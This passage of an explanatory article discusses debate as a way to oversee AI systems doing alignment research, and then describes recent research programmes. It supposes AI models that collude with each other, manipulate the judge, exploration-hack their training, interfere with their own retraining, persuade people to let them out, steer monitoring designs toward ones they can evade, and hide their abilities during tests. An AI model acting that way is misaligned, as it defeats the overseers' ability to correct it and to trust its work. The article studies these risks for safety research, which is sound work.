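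The company might also fail to follow its own rules. When a reader predicted that the AI systems would persuade someone to let them out, an author agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest part of the sketch and added that the agent might interfere with its own retraining. Where one action can be catastrophic, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating many candidate actions before the model takes any, but they don't expect this to solve the problem completely.

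### Could the debaters collude?

Two copies of one model might agree to ignore each other's flaws, as Chen and colleagues also feared. An author replied that the exploration guarantees are meant to prevent this. Suppose both debaters keep quiet about a flaw in Alice's argument and each wins half the time. Bob could win far more often by pointing out the flaw. If he tries this in training, the reward makes him more likely to do it again, and the agreement breaks down. The collusion can last only if Bob never tries this, which is a form of exploration hacking. The reply is sound, but it makes the case depend even more on a guarantee that nobody can yet provide.

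Irving wants the debaters to be similar, so that Alice can't hide things from Bob if he can also see her reasoning or the material she is working from. But similar debaters could also collude more easily than two different models.

The model that simulates the human judge could also join in. The author conceded that the sketch barely covers this, but expected this model to be much less capable than the debaters and perhaps unable to carry out such a plan. The developer would have to test whether that expectation holds.

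Even debaters that are really competing might try to manipulate the judge instead of informing it. One reader expected a "manipulation tug-of-war". The author was also unsure, but thought recursive debate would favour honesty because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency. Critics bluffed in the 2026 training experiments, which gives the reader's view some support, though those debates involved almost no recursion.

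### Are truthful answers enough?

In the sketch, an honest model is one that gives correct answers. AISI's agenda uses the word differently, since it allows that an automated researcher could be honest but wrong. It treats honesty as necessary but not sufficient for trusting automated research.

Correct answers may not be enough either. A paper can mislead without containing a false sentence, and many research questions have several good answers. Suppose two designs for a monitoring system work equally well, but a future model could evade one more easily. The AI researcher could recommend the easier one to evade every time, and a debate about whether the design works would reveal no problem. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems for outside researchers, asks for methods that would force the model to choose at random between equally good answers, or prove that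 it isn't using the choice for another purpose. Debating each action as well as the final paper helps somewhat, but Buhl and colleagues think catching many small, individually harmless choices may require other methods.

Some of the most important questions may also be unsuitable for debate. A reader pointed out that the safety of releasing the next AI system depends on how the whole world will respond, and no chain of sub-claims can come close to proving that. The sketch avoids such questions by limiting the model to technical research.

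### Who still pursues debate?

Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team was putting most of its effort into experiments on various forms of debate. The team wants weak overseers to be able to give strong systems good incentives during training, and the training study by Kenton and colleagues appeared in August 2026. The safety methods that Shah and Farquhar describe as already in production are different ones, such as probes that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse.

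In its list of open problems, UK AISI calls debate "among the most promising candidates" for overseeing highly capable systems, but says that every existing version is insufficient in some way. The list is part of the Alignment Project, a funding programme that covers many other topics. In February 2026, AISI announced the programme's first 60 grantees and total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

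Irving and Pfau, who co-wrote the sketch, have since left AISI to help found Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026. Debate is part of one of its several lines of alignment research. The founders write that a method like debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them, so they want to combine debate with research on how neural networks learn. They aim to prove guarantees only for training processes that meet certain assumptions, not for neural networks themselves. Resolution later announced a $160 million grant, $52 million of which depends on its hiring and computing needs.

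In an interview with 80,000 Hours that same month, Irving said that no method for overseeing stronger models definitely works at scale, and that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution. Debates between current models break down after a few turns, whereas people can argue for hours. Irving expects the leading AI companies to combine some form of oversight with close monitoring and training models to have good character.

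Buhl and colleagues also suggest combining debate with other evidence, such as tests that tempt a model to misbehave. Several imperfect arguments can make a reasonable case if they fail for different reasons. But a model that can hide its abilities during debate training might also recognise such a test, and then both kinds of evidence would fail.
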